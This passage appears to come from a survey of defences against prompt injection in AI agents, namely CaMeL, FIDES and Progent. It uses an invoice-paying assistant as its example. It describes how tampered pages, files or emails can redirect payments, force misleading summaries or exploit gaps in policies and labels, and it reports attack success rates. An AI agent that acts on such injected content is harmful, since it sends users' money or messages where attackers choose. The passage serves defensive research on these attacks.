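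FIDES achieves the same result differently. It keeps the page's text hidden in a variable, and the payment policy rejects an untrusted account. If the planner reads the page directly, the whole context becomes untrusted and the assistant can't pay anyone without permission.

Progent has more difficulty here because, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, it checks a tool's arguments but doesn't track where they came from. The first policy might allow a payment under $500 to any account, since the user's request doesn't include an account number. If the model that writes the rules then reads the supplier's page, it could limit payments to the false account. That update only removes permissions, so it would take effect without approval.

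The first policy would be at fault because it already allowed the false payment. Progent lets people write fixed rules that apply to every task and override the ones the model generates. A fixed rule forbidding payments to accounts outside the address book would stop the payment.

### False data and misleading summaries

A fixed plan limits which actions an agent can take, but the information the agent uses may still be false. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice if it is due. The quarantined model reads the page and answers yes or no, and a false date on the page can change the answer. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count this as a breach of CaMeL's protection, because the user's request allowed both outcomes.

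Costa and colleagues make a similar argument for FIDES, where a yes-or-no answer gives the untrusted text at most one bit of influence. More generally, a choice among n options carries at most

log₂ n

bits, so a list of four possible actions carries two. The limit makes it very hard to smuggle in a new instruction, but it says little about the possible harm. One bit is enough to decide whether $480 leaves the account.

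A misleading summary may not break any rule about tools. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the separate model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the person the user chose. They suggest that a stricter policy could require the text of a message to come from trusted sources. That would prevent the misleading summary, but it would also stop the agent from ever sending a summary of an outsider's email.

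The CaMeL and Progent papers both explicitly exclude attacks that only change text. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product over another. Shi and colleagues see Progent as one layer among several and suggest adding filters for tool outputs, but those filters would again have to recognise hostile text.

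### Who writes the policies

The comparison with dropped privileges is also imperfect here. The Unix helper needed no new rules because the operating system already records which files each user may read. Someone has to decide which sources may determine a payee, because no existing record specifies this. This can make CaMeL hard to move from one setting to another. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison, partly because CaMeL's policies are specific to particular benchmarks.

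People also make mistakes when they write policies. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* concludes that every enforcement mechanism it reviewed assumes an honest policy author, and that none deals with errors in the policies. It cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public software projects. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps. Progent should do better than these lists because it blocks anything its rules don't allow, but a rule that allows too much would still leave a gap.

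Labels can be wrong too. If a user pastes text from a website into a request, the software treats it as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which data can pick up labels from everything it touches until the labels no longer distinguish anything. The paper suggests replacing them with estimates of how much each source influenced a result, which would make the protection less certain.

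Even correct policies can leave gaps. *SoK* (2026) notes that data transfers that are each allowed may cause harm in combination. CaMeL's designers showed that it can leak information indirectly. Garby and colleagues found further gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels, and built their own system with computer-checked proofs that its label rules hold for every program it can run. The proofs still depend on developers labeling sources correctly and putting checks on sensitive tools.

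To reduce the labour of writing policies, Shi and colleagues have a language model write them. Their solver reliably detects when an update would add permissions, but it can't detect whether the first policy allowed too much. They offer human review for sensitive uses, and in their tests that review removed the last 1% of successful attacks.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Fixed plans are least suited to requests such as "read this file and do what it says". The user wants the file to determine the actions, so a genuine file and a tampered one need the same permissions. When Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL a task like this with its policies off, the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool requested in the file. The file's contents could therefore determine the actions again even though the plan was fixed, and two attacks succeeded.

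Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers who consider this limit worth accepting for better security. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". That seems reasonable for an assistant that only pays invoices, but less so for a coding agent that has to read and follow unfamiliar documentation.

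Another option is to ask the user whenever untrusted data would determine an important action, as CaMeL can. This allows more tasks but brings back approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks that depend on untrusted data in this way the deepest open problem for this kind of defence, because nobody has a general account of which ones an agent can do safely.

Garby and colleagues let the planner mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable before reading its contents. On the banking tasks, their agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies enabled, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without this marking, the agent blocked the attack but also failed at genuine tasks of the same kind.

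*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests trusting documents more when software can verify their origin, such as instructions that a known supplier has digitally signed. If the invoice assistant accepted only signed payment details, someone who broke into the supplier's website couldn't change the payee without the signing key. The company would still have to decide which suppliers to trust and how much an invoice can authorise.
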